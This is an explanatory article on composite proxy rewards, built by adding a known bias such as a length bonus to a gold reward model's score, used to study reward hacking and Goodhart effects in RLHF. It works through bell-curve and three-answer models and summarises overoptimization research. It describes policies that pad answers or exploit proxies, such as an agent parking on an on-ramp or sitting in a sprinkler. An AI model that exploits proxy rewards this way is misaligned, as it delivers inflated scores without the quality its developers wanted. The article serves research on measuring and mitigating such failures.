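# Proxy rewards made by adding a known bias to a gold reward model's score

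## Gold rewards, planted biases and two kinds of Goodhart effect

A composite proxy reward is a scoring function for a language model's answers with a known flaw built into it. A researcher makes one by taking a score that the experiment treats as the truth and adding a bonus for a feature that has little to do with quality, such as length. The researcher then trains a model on the sum, or uses the sum to choose among a model's answers, and separately records the score without the bonus to see how much quality rose or fell as the sum went up. Researchers use these experiments to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score without getting better at what the score's designers cared about.

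### Reward models and the methods that optimize against them

The problem comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. Next they collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Finally they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers get higher scores. Some newer systems replace the reward model with a judge, a general-purpose language model that grades each answer against written criteria.

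Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a reward and requires no training. It draws n answers from the reference policy (the model before optimization) and keeps the one with the highest reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains the model. For each prompt, it draws a group of answers, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Only reward differences within the group matter, so a bonus that every answer receives equally has no effect.

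Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and researchers measure the distance by the KL divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where x is the prompt and y the answer. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favors answers that the old one rarely gave. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Developers often subtract β times this quantity from the reward during training, as a penalty for drifting. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus that penalty has an exact form: it takes each answer's probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by exp(U/β), where U is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, an answer that scores one point higher than another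 gains a factor of e², about 7.4, in relative probability.

Researchers long used the formula log n − (n−1)/n for the divergence of best-of-n. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, for which the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat.

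### The recipe

Nobody can measure an answer's true quality directly. Human judgments approximate it, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that tracing how quality changes under optimization takes a very large number of them, because the effects are small and there are many measurements to make. To avoid that expense, they treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality. A model used this way is called a gold reward, or V. It can score millions of answers cheaply, and it gives the same answer the same score every time.

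A gold reward can't be used to check its own accuracy. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A gold reward may contain similar mistakes, and every experiment built on it will count them as quality.

The composite proxy is then

$$U = V + \alpha B,$$

with B some feature of the answer and α its weight. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use almost exactly this formula. They take a judge's ordinary score and add α = 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature. Their reason for planting a bias is that an ordinary judge has many biases tangled together, so that an observer who sees the policy exploiting the judge can rarely trace the behavior to a single source. They are also careful about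 the word "unbiased", which in their notation means only that no bonus has gone into the score.

For example, suppose the bias B is an answer's length in hundreds of words, α is 0.2, and the gold reward V has a standard deviation of one across the reference policy's answers. An answer of 150 words with a gold reward of 0.9 gets U = 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. An answer of 450 words with a gold reward of 0.5 gets U = 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Best-of-n between these two answers picks the longer one, whose gold reward is 0.4 lower.

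Small decisions by the experimenter can reverse that outcome. At α = 0.1 the short answer wins, 1.05 to 0.95. If α stayed at 0.2 but length were counted in single words, the long answer would get a bonus of 90, and the gold reward would no longer affect the choice. The scale of V matters too, since a weight of 0.5 is small if gold rewards range over ten points and very large if they range over half a point. Capping the bonus can also change the result. With α at 0.2 and a bonus that stops growing at 300 words, the long answer falls to 1.1 and loses. An uncapped bonus grows with every further word, whereas a yes-or-no bonus like the one in Wang and colleagues' experiments can never add more than α. The choice of feature determines how the bonus relates to quality, because some features occur mostly in good answers, some mostly in bad ones, and a model may almost never produce others by chance.

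### Regressional and extremal effects

The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. In a 2017 forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant split it into four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them in more detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that work in *New paper* (2018), which restates the mechanisms with U for the proxy and V for the goal. Two of the four matter most for composite proxies.

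The regressional effect requires only an imperfect proxy. If the proxy U equals the goal V plus some noise, then a response with a very high U probably has a high V, but its noise is probably high too. Selecting on U therefore selects partly for noise, and V comes out lower than U would suggest. MIRI's example is basketball, where height helps, but a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6'3". Picking tall people still produces a better team than picking at random. In its simplest form, the regressional effect makes gains smaller than the proxy suggests, but the goal still rises.

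The extremal effect occurs when optimization reaches unusual cases where the relation between proxy and goal differs from the one that held among typical cases. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this effect into two kinds. In "model insufficiency", the relationship fitted to a limited range of observations is too simple, and terms that were too small to notice in that range become large outside it. In "change in regime", the relationship itself is different in the new region, as when a wind gauge starts reading low above the speeds it can tolerate. In both cases, the value of the goal can fall. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional effect to interpolating within known data and the extremal effect to extrapolating beyond it.

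The other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial. In the causal kind, somebody intervenes on a proxy that was correlated with the goal but does not cause it. In the adversarial kind, another agent with different aims exploits the choice of proxy.

A given failure may not belong to only one category. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms "often occur together", and they discuss a metric that depends on the goal plus a factor X that the regulator has ignored, which is close to V + αB. If X is distributed like the error the regulator already expected, they classify the result as a worse regressional effect. If X has a different distribution or contains a nonlinearity, they classify it as extremal. The formula U = V + αB therefore doesn't determine the type of failure by itself. A length bonus may act like noise among answers of ordinary length, then produce an extremal failure once the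 policy starts writing much longer ones, such as ten-page replies to yes-or-no questions.

The distinction matters in practice because the two effects need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional effect the easiest to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. That correction doesn't help where nobody has observed how the proxy relates to the goal.

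### When the proxy is learned

The best-known measurements of these effects come from an experiment in which the proxy's errors arose from training, with no planted bias. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as gold to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, and measured how the gold reward changed.

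At first proxy and gold rose together. Later the gold reward turned downward while the proxy kept climbing, the pattern that goes by the name of overoptimization. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues defined a distance as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy,

$$d := \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{init})},$$

and found that the gold reward R, set to zero at the start, followed

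$$R_{bon}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{bon} - \beta_{bon}\, d)$$

for best-of-n and

$$R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{RL} - \beta_{RL} \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. These α's and β's are fitted coefficients and have nothing to do with the weight of a bonus or the strength of a KL penalty.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α_bon/(2β_bon) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, where optimization has lost everything it gained. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently and reaches zero at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Its slope at the origin is infinite, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of training, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The parabola has stronger support than a good fit alone, because they chose its form after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the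 results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. By n = 100, the selected answer was about a tornado, with a far higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored this above the riddle's correct answer, a sponge, so the gold reward is the true reward only by the experiment's convention.

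Gao and colleagues also tried to match the coefficients to Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Their appendix uses an identity to show that if the gold reward is normally distributed and the noise is independent and either normal or tightly bounded, the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy, so a fall must have another cause. They interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α as the size of the regressional effect, and they expect the extremal effect to explain most of β and hence most of the decline. In support of this, β shrinks smoothly as the proxy reward model gets larger, which would make sense if larger reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

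This reading is reasonable, but the experiment does not test it. The regressional half depends on the proxy score growing roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fit the best-of-n proxy scores poorly. The extremal half depends on the noise being well behaved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the sum of a goal and a random discrepancy, and finds that if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. So simply adding noise can do harm even if the relationship between proxy and goal does not change. Gao and colleagues allow for this by listing noise that violates their assumptions as one possible cause of the fall.

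They also found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimization across methods. Adding a KL penalty did not change the relation between divergence and gold reward, and its effect was similar to stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work has extended the pattern and filled in one of its gaps. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions against a written grading rubric reached a peak gold score of 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score went on to 72%. The gap that Gao and colleagues left was the role of data: they found that more comparisons helped, but no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons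 and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Moving the policy further than the data can support brings no additional gain and risks a loss. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, peak gold reward closely tracked √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

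A developer can use a law of this kind to decide how far to optimize, but not to find out what the proxy got wrong. Gao and colleagues' discussion of length shows the difficulty. As an example of extremal Goodhart, they imagine a reward model that learned "longer is better" from data in which that was always true, then applied it to lengths where it no longer was. As an example of causal Goodhart, they imagine one that rewards length because informative answers tend to be long, so a policy can pad its answers without making them more informative. In both cases the policy writes too much, which they had seen in other experiments. With a learned proxy, a researcher can subtract the gold reward from the proxy reward to measure the error on any answer, but that single number combines every misjudgment. In a composite proxy, the difference is αB by construction, so the experimenter can set α to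 zero, run everything else again, and find out whether the planted bias caused the fall in gold reward.

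## A length bonus worked out by hand

In simple cases where V, B and α are all known, a little algebra gives the gold reward at any strength of optimization, without an experiment. In one small model with a length bonus, quality and length follow bell curves, and the gold reward never reverses direction, however far optimization goes. In another, there are only three kinds of answer, and the gold reward rises from about 0.1 to 0.85 and then falls toward −1, even though the proxy looks excellent at the start.

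### Bell curves

Suppose the reference policy's answers to a prompt have quality V and length L, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. An answer with L = 2 is then two standard deviations longer than average. Let ρ be the correlation between quality and length, and let the two be jointly Gaussian, so that any weighted sum of them also follows a bell curve. The proxy is U = V + αL. Its variance is 1 + 2αρ + α² and its covariance with V is 1 + αρ, so

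$$\mathrm{corr}(U,V) = \frac{1+\alpha\rho}{\sqrt{1+2\alpha\rho+\alpha^2}}.$$

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier to derive the factor exp(U/β) in the KL-regularized optimum. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the objective. So U − β log(π/π_ref) must be the same for every answer, and solving for π gives the factor exp(U/β).

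Multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a weighted sum moves its center and leaves its shape alone. The new averages are

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \frac{1+\alpha\rho}{\beta}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[L] = \frac{\alpha+\rho}{\beta}.$$

The proxy's average rises by (1 + 2αρ + α²)/β. Measured in U's own standard deviations, that is a rise of √(1 + 2αρ + α²)/β, and the KL divergence between two Gaussians of the same shape is half the square of this distance. Solving for 1/β and substituting gives

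$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \mathrm{corr}(U,V)\,\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}}.$$

At a divergence of 8 nats, roughly that of best-of-8,100, a policy that optimizes V directly gains √(2 × 8) = 4 standard deviations of quality. With α = 1 and ρ = 0, the proxy's correlation with V is 1/√2, so a policy that optimizes the proxy gains only 2.83, which is the regressional effect. Length also rises by 2.83, so the proxy score rises by 5.66, half of it from length.

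With α = 3 and ρ = −0.5, the length bonus is heavy and longer answers tend to be worse. The correlation between proxy and gold is −0.5/√7, or about −0.19. At 8 nats, the gold reward has fallen to −0.76 and length has risen by 3.8.

The gold reward doesn't peak in any of these cases, and it can't at any other weight, because it is a straight line in the square root of the KL divergence. The sign of 1 + αρ determines whether the line goes up or down, and at ρ = −0.5 the sign changes at α = 2. A straight line corresponds to the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted when the coefficient that bends the gold reward downward is zero.

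The same pattern holds for best-of-n. In a joint Gaussian, the average V among answers with a given U is linear in U, so the expected gold reward of the selected answer is corr(U,V) times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For n = 100, this expected maximum is about 2.51, so with α = 1 and ρ = 0 the selected answer has an average gold reward of 1.77.

In this model, if the bonus does harm, it does so from the first step, and a researcher could detect the problem beforehand as a negative correlation among ordinary answers. This depends on the assumption that quality and length stay related in the same way four standard deviations out, which rules out an extremal effect.

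### Three kinds of answer

Suppose the reference policy produces three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers (90%) have V = 0 and L = 0. Good answers (9.9%) have V = 1 and L = 1, since a good answer takes some space. Padded answers (0.1%) have V = −1 and L = 6. At α = 0.5, their proxy scores are 0, 1.5 and 2 respectively.

Multiplying each probability by exp(4U) gives the unnormalized weights of the optimized policy at 1/β = 4. Ordinary answers keep a weight of 0.9, good ones get 0.099 × e⁶ = 39.9, and padded ones get 0.001 × e⁸ = 2.98. The weights sum to 43.8, so the expected gold reward is (39.9 − 2.98)/43.8 = 0.84. The same calculation at other values of 1/β gives the following.

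| 1/β | Ordinary | Good | Padded | Expected proxy | Expected gold | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1% | 91.1% | 6.8% | 1.50 | 0.84 | 2.2 |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 64.5% | 35.5% | 1.68 | 0.29 | 3.3 |
| 12 | under 0.1% | 19.7% | 80.3% | 1.90 | −0.61 | 5.5 |

The gold reward peaks at 0.85 when 1/β ≈ 3.6, then falls through overoptimization. Past 1/β ≈ 8.8, the policy is worse than the one it started from. Best-of-n behaves similarly. Its gold reward peaks at 0.91 near n = 38 and drops below zero at about n = 700, when the n samples are more likely than not to include a padded answer.

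In the reference policy, U and V have a correlation of 0.97. That is a much better figure than the 0.71 of the bell-curve model with α = 1, whose gold reward rises forever. To see why correlation misleads here, differentiate the expected gold reward with respect to the strength of optimization:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(U,V).$$

The covariance on the right is the one under the current policy π, so the reference policy's correlation gives only the direction of the first step. In the bell-curve model, optimization moves the center of the distribution without changing its shape, so the covariance stays at 1 + αρ and every later step goes in the same direction as the first. In the three-answer model, optimization changes which answers account for most of the variation. At the start, nearly all the variation is between ordinary and good answers, which the proxy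 ranks correctly. By the peak, ordinary answers are down to 4%, and most of the remaining variation is between good and padded answers, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

That makes this an extremal failure, although V, L and α never change. The proxy and the gold reward disagree only on a kind of answer that the reference policy almost never gives. Testing a sample would probably not reveal the problem, because a hundred reference answers have a 90% chance of containing no padded one. In such a sample U equals 1.5 times V, so the measured correlation would be 1.

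### How large the bonus must be

With unlimited optimization, the policy gives only the answers with the highest proxy reward. Good answers get 1 + α and padded ones get −1 + 6α, which are equal at α = 0.4. The gold reward approaches 1 if α is below 0.4 and −1 if it is above. At exactly 0.4, ordinary answers disappear, good and padded ones keep their original ratio of 99 to 1, and the gold reward approaches 0.98. Any two answers have equal proxy rewards when α is the difference in their quality divided by the difference in their length, which here is 2/5.

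The flip is abrupt only in the limit. Padded answers start out 99 times rarer than good ones, and they catch up when

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{\ln 99}{5\alpha - 2}.$$

This happens at 1/β = 1.5 when α = 1, at 9.2 when α = 0.5, and only at 92 when α = 0.41. Two experimenters who stopped at 1/β = 20 would report a gold reward of −0.99 for α = 0.5 and 0.95 for α = 0.41. The second would probably call the bonus harmless, which is true only for that amount of optimization. The tipping point can't be predicted from the correlation in the reference policy, which is 0.98 at α = 0.4 and 0.97 at α = 0.5.

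### A limit on the loss

However the answers are distributed, the bonus can do only so much damage if the feature B has a limited range. Let R be the largest difference in B between two answers to the same prompt. Let y_U be the answer with the highest proxy reward and y_V the one with the highest gold reward. Because y_U wins under the proxy,

$$V(y_U) + \alpha B(y_U) \;\ge\; V(y_V) + \alpha B(y_V),$$

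and therefore

$$V(y_V) - V(y_U) \;\le\; \alpha\,[B(y_U) - B(y_V)] \;\le\; \alpha R.$$

The answer with the highest proxy score has a gold score at most αR below that of the best available answer. The argument doesn't require a complete list of answers, so the same bound holds within every set of n answers drawn from the reference policy.

A similar argument works for policies. Write J_V(π) for the expected gold reward minus β times the KL divergence, and J_U(π) for the same quantity with the proxy in place of the gold reward. The two differ by α times the average of B. If π_U maximizes J_U and π_V maximizes J_V, then

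$$J_V(\pi_V) - J_V(\pi_U) \;\le\; \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_U}[B] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_V}[B]\big) \;\le\; \alpha R.$$

This version limits the loss in gold reward minus KL cost. The gold reward alone can differ by more, since the two policies may have spent different amounts of divergence. Still, a floor for the gold reward follows. The reference policy has no KL cost, so J_V(π_V) is at least the reference policy's average gold reward, and

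$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_U}[V] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{ref}[V] + \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi_U\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) - \alpha R.$$

A policy that exactly optimizes the proxy can never end up more than αR below its starting point. This bound does not apply to a GRPO run that ends at a different policy.

No smaller limit holds in general. Suppose one answer has a gold reward just under αR and no bonus, while another has a gold reward of zero and the full bonus. The proxy scores the second answer higher, and choosing it loses just under αR of gold reward.

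For a yes-or-no feature, R is 1 and the loss is at most α, so the one-bit bonus of 0.5 that Wang and colleagues used can lower the gold reward by up to half a point at the optimum. Length has a much larger range. If gold rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can lose more than 1 under any proxy, so the bound αR is informative only when it is below 1. At α = 0.2 per hundred words, αR reaches 1 once one answer can be 500 words longer than another. For a model that can write 4,000 words, αR is about 8.

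The three-answer model is already past this point. Its lengths run from 0 to 6, so αR is 3, while the gap between its best and worst answers is 2. Capping the bonus at L = 3 lowers αR to 1.5. Choosing a padded answer over a good one would lower the gold score by 2, more than the 1.5 allowed, so the proxy can no longer prefer the padded answer. In the bell-curve model, length is unbounded, and with α = 3 and ρ = −0.5 the shortfall against optimizing V grows without limit. It is 4.76 at 8 nats and twice that at 32.

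### Correlated proxies and a tomato garden

A guarantee that requires a small gap between proxy and gold excludes many cases that people care about. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject definitions that require the two to differ by at most a constant, because in many realistic cases the gap is arbitrarily large in some situations. An uncapped length bonus is one such case.

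Their own definition starts from a base policy, which serves as the reference policy. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, measured on the base policy's behavior, equals r, where r is greater than zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulation that uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The optimized policy parks a car on the highway on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic fast but leaves everyone behind that car waiting indefinitely.

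Under this definition, the loss of gold reward from the bell-curve proxy with α = 3 and ρ = −0.5 doesn't count as hacking, because a negatively correlated proxy was never a reasonable one. The three-answer proxy at α = 0.5 has a correlation of 0.97 and can be hacked. Its policy at 1/β = 12 is hacking, because the gold reward is −0.61, below the starting value of 0.098. Its policy at 1/β = 8 is not, because the gold reward is 0.29, still above the start, although it has fallen by two thirds from its peak. Overoptimization begins at the peak, and hacking begins later, once the gold reward has lost its whole gain over the starting value.

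Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. For the single-answer case, with σ for standard deviations under the reference policy, it reads

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]-\mathbb{E}_{ref}[V]}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{ref}[U]}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where χ² is the average of π/π_ref under the new policy, minus one. Like the KL divergence, χ² measures how far the policy has moved. It uses the probability ratio itself where the KL divergence uses its logarithm, so it reacts much more strongly to answers that used to be very rare. Between 1/β = 4 and 1/β = 12 in the three-answer model, the KL divergence goes from 2.2 to 5.5 while χ² goes from 12 to 644.

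In that model the bound is close to the true change. At 1/β = 4, 8 and 12 it guarantees changes in gold reward of at least +0.67, +0.19 and −0.71, and the true changes are +0.75, +0.19 and −0.70. In the bell-curve model with α = 1 and ρ = 0, the bound is useless. At 8 nats χ² is about 8.9 million, and the bound allows a fall of nearly 3,000 standard deviations when the gold reward actually rises by 2.83. The bound has to cover every gold reward with the given correlation, including those that collapse on rare answers, and a researcher can't tell from the correlation alone which kind they have.

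Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to maximize its return under that worst case, meaning the least favorable reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their bound is slightly different, and in the three-answer model it equals the true change. This is because only two reward functions in that model share a given mean, variance and correlation with the proxy, and V is the less favorable one. They also point out that the correlation doesn't constrain the reward for actions the reference policy never takes, so the worst-case reward for those actions can be arbitrarily low.

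Both bounds depend on r. In a composite proxy the experimenter can calculate it, but a designer with an ordinary proxy has to estimate or assume it. If the designer's sample contains no padded answer, the estimate is r = 1, the penalty term is zero, and every gain in the proxy counts as real under the formula.

Composite proxies predate their use with language models. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small grid environments in which an agent sees one reward (U) while a hidden "performance function" (V) records what the designers wanted. In the tomato-watering environment, the agent should keep plants watered, but at one location every plant appears watered. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the true reward depends on how many plants are watered, and the proxy adds a reward for standing in the sprinkler, at the end of a narrow hallway.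 The proxy is therefore V + αB, where B is one at the sprinkler and zero everywhere else.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a base policy on the true reward and made a tenth of its actions random to leave room for improvement. Its true reward was 5.86. Training on the proxy without any penalty lowered this to 2.35, while training on the true reward raised it to 8.54 (all medians of five runs). The failure resembles the one with padded answers because the proxy correlates with the true reward across the base policy's behavior but is wrong in one corner of the grid.

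The tomato environment also shows how a small bonus can add up to more than the αR limit. An agent collects the same bonus at every step it stays at the sprinkler, so the total grows with time there, just as an uncapped length bonus grows with length. Leike and colleagues limit their episodes to 100 steps, so the total can be up to 100 times the single-step bonus.

In this environment, the benefit of a penalty for drifting depended on what the penalty measured. With a KL penalty on the choice of action at each step, the best true reward was 6.33. With a χ² penalty on the places the agent visits and what it does there, it was 9.17. Training on the true reward itself scored lower than 9.17, so that run must have missed the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference between the penalties by noting that slight changes in each action can add up to a very different destination.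 For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two ways of measuring are equivalent, so the only remaining choice is between KL and χ². In their test with a learned reward model, χ² had a small advantage, reaching 16.94 against 16.81 for KL, from a start of 16.37. They also chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, and Liu and colleagues object that a designer cannot do this in practice.

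### The extra tilt factor

Gans starts from the reward r = αq + (1−α)s, where q is the probability that an answer is acceptable and s is a spurious feature. Here α is the weight on q, so a larger α means a better proxy, whereas in V + αB it is the weight on the bonus. Dividing r by α gives a composite proxy with gold reward q and bonus s, weighted by (1−α)/α.

The result answers a natural question: what does the bias do to the distribution of quality? In the notation of V + αB, group the reference answers by their gold reward v. The optimized policy then gives each group a probability proportional to

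$$p_{ref}(v)\; e^{v/\beta}\; m(v), \qquad m(v) = \mathbb{E}_{ref}\!\left[e^{\alpha B/\beta} \,\middle|\, V = v\right].$$

Optimizing the gold reward alone would give the first two factors. The bias affects quality only through the factor m(v), the average of exp(αB/β) among reference answers of quality v.

In the bell-curve model, m(v) is proportional to exp(αρv/β), so multiplying it by the gold reward's factor, exp(v/β), gives exp((1+αρ)v/β). When ρ is negative, the bias works against quality, and once α exceeds −1/ρ, it outweighs the gold reward. In the three-answer model at 1/β = 12, the gold reward favors good answers over padded ones by a factor of e²⁴, while m favors padded ones by e³⁰. The net effect is a factor of e⁶, or about 403, in favor of padding. The reference policy gives 99 good answers for each padded one, so the optimized policy gives about four padded answers for each good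 one, as the table shows.

Gans also illustrates the danger with three answers. Two common ones, at 49% each, have acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a rare one, at 2%, has 0.4. Their spurious scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. With α = 0.6, the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare answer has the highest reward by a small margin. Reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 before optimization, yet expected acceptability falls from 0.743 toward 0.4 as optimization increases without limit.

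The example is correct, but its bonus weight of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, is only slightly above 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, the threshold above which the rare answer wins. Expected acceptability therefore first rises to about 0.86 and falls below its starting value only when the strength of optimization exceeds 120, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. A developer who stopped at any moderate strength would have a better model than before. Gans recommends a stronger KL penalty where the reward may be wrong, but in this example even a weak one is enough to keep acceptability above its starting value.

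If the bias B is independent of quality V, then m(v) is the same for every v and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. At a given β, the policy then has the same distribution of quality as it would without the bonus. The bell-curve formulas give the same result. When ρ = 0, the expected gold reward is 1/β whatever the weight of the bonus.

The earlier drop from 4 to 2.83 arose because that comparison held the KL divergence fixed at 8 nats, not β. With α = 1 and ρ = 0, four of those nats go into quality and four into length. Optimizing V alone at the same β would reach the same 2.83 with only 4 nats. An irrelevant bonus therefore lengthens answers without reducing quality if the developer fixes β, but in this example it removes almost 30% of the quality gain if the developer stops at a fixed divergence. The cancellation requires m(v) to be finite, and for a heavy-tailed bias m(v) is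 infinite at every β.

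## Bias terms that behave like random error

When m(v) is infinite, the formula for the optimized policy does not apply. To study optimization in this case, theorists replace the planted feature with a random error X whose distribution they choose, so that U = V + X. If X is independent of V, the errors on good and bad answers come from the same distribution, so any failure is regressional. The gold reward may then grow without limit, level off or fall back to its starting value, depending on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

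### Selecting on a noisy score

The mildest case is the identity in the appendix of Gao and colleagues. It assumes that V is normally distributed and that X is independent of it and either normal or confined to within δ of its mean. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,\big(u-\mathbb{E}[V]-\mathbb{E}[X]\big) + \varepsilon.$$

The remainder ε is zero for normal errors. For bounded errors, it shrinks faster than Var(X) as δ goes to zero. If the gold reward V and the error X both have mean zero and variance one, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2. If the error's variance is 4 instead, the expected gold reward is 0.8. In both cases, a higher proxy score means a higher expected gold reward.

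That conclusion depends on the shape of the error. Suppose half the answers are good (V = 1), half are bad (V = 0), and a developer keeps only answers with U of at least t. A bad answer is kept if its error X is at least t, and a good one if X is at least t − 1. The odds that a kept answer is good are P(X ≥ t − 1) to P(X ≥ t). The table gives the share of kept answers that are good for a normal error with a standard deviation of one, an exponential error with P(X ≥ x) = e^(−x), and a power-law error with P(X ≥ x) = 1/x³ for x above 1.

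| Threshold t | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Under the normal distribution, an error of at least 10 is about 15,000 times rarer than an error of at least 9, so an answer with one point of quality is far more likely to reach a score of 10 than an answer with none. Under the power law, an error of at least 100 is only 3% rarer than an error of at least 99. One point of quality therefore hardly affects an answer's chance of reaching 100, and the answers that reach it are the ones with the largest errors. The exponential distribution is the borderline case, because each additional point makes an error 2.7 times rarer, however large the error already is.

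The failure in the power-law column is purely regressional, yet it destroys nearly the whole gain. "Regressional" describes only the source of a failure, which can be large or small. If the error is independent of quality, however, selecting answers that pass a proxy-score threshold can't push the average gold reward below its starting value, because a better answer always needs a smaller error to pass. The same is true of best-of-n and of the KL-regularized optimum where it exists. If any of these methods leaves the average gold reward lower than it began, the error must depend on quality.

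Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of the outer columns. If errors of t + 1 become vanishingly rare compared with errors of t as t grows, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the average V above the threshold goes to infinity. If the error is instead subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V returns to what it was without selection, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

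They also simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. In most cases, the gold reward V had twice the standard deviation of the error, which gives a correlation of 0.89 between proxy and gold reward. With normal errors, V rose throughout. With lognormal or Student-t errors, V rose and then declined, and in five of six cases the decline began at an n between roughly 100 and 1,000. With Lévy-distributed errors, whose tail is so heavy that their variance is infinite, V never rose noticeably.

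### What a KL penalty can't prevent

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty does not always keep the policy away from such outliers. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive c, P(X > x) multiplied by e^(cx) goes to infinity as x grows. If the proxy reward under a reference policy has such a tail and a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

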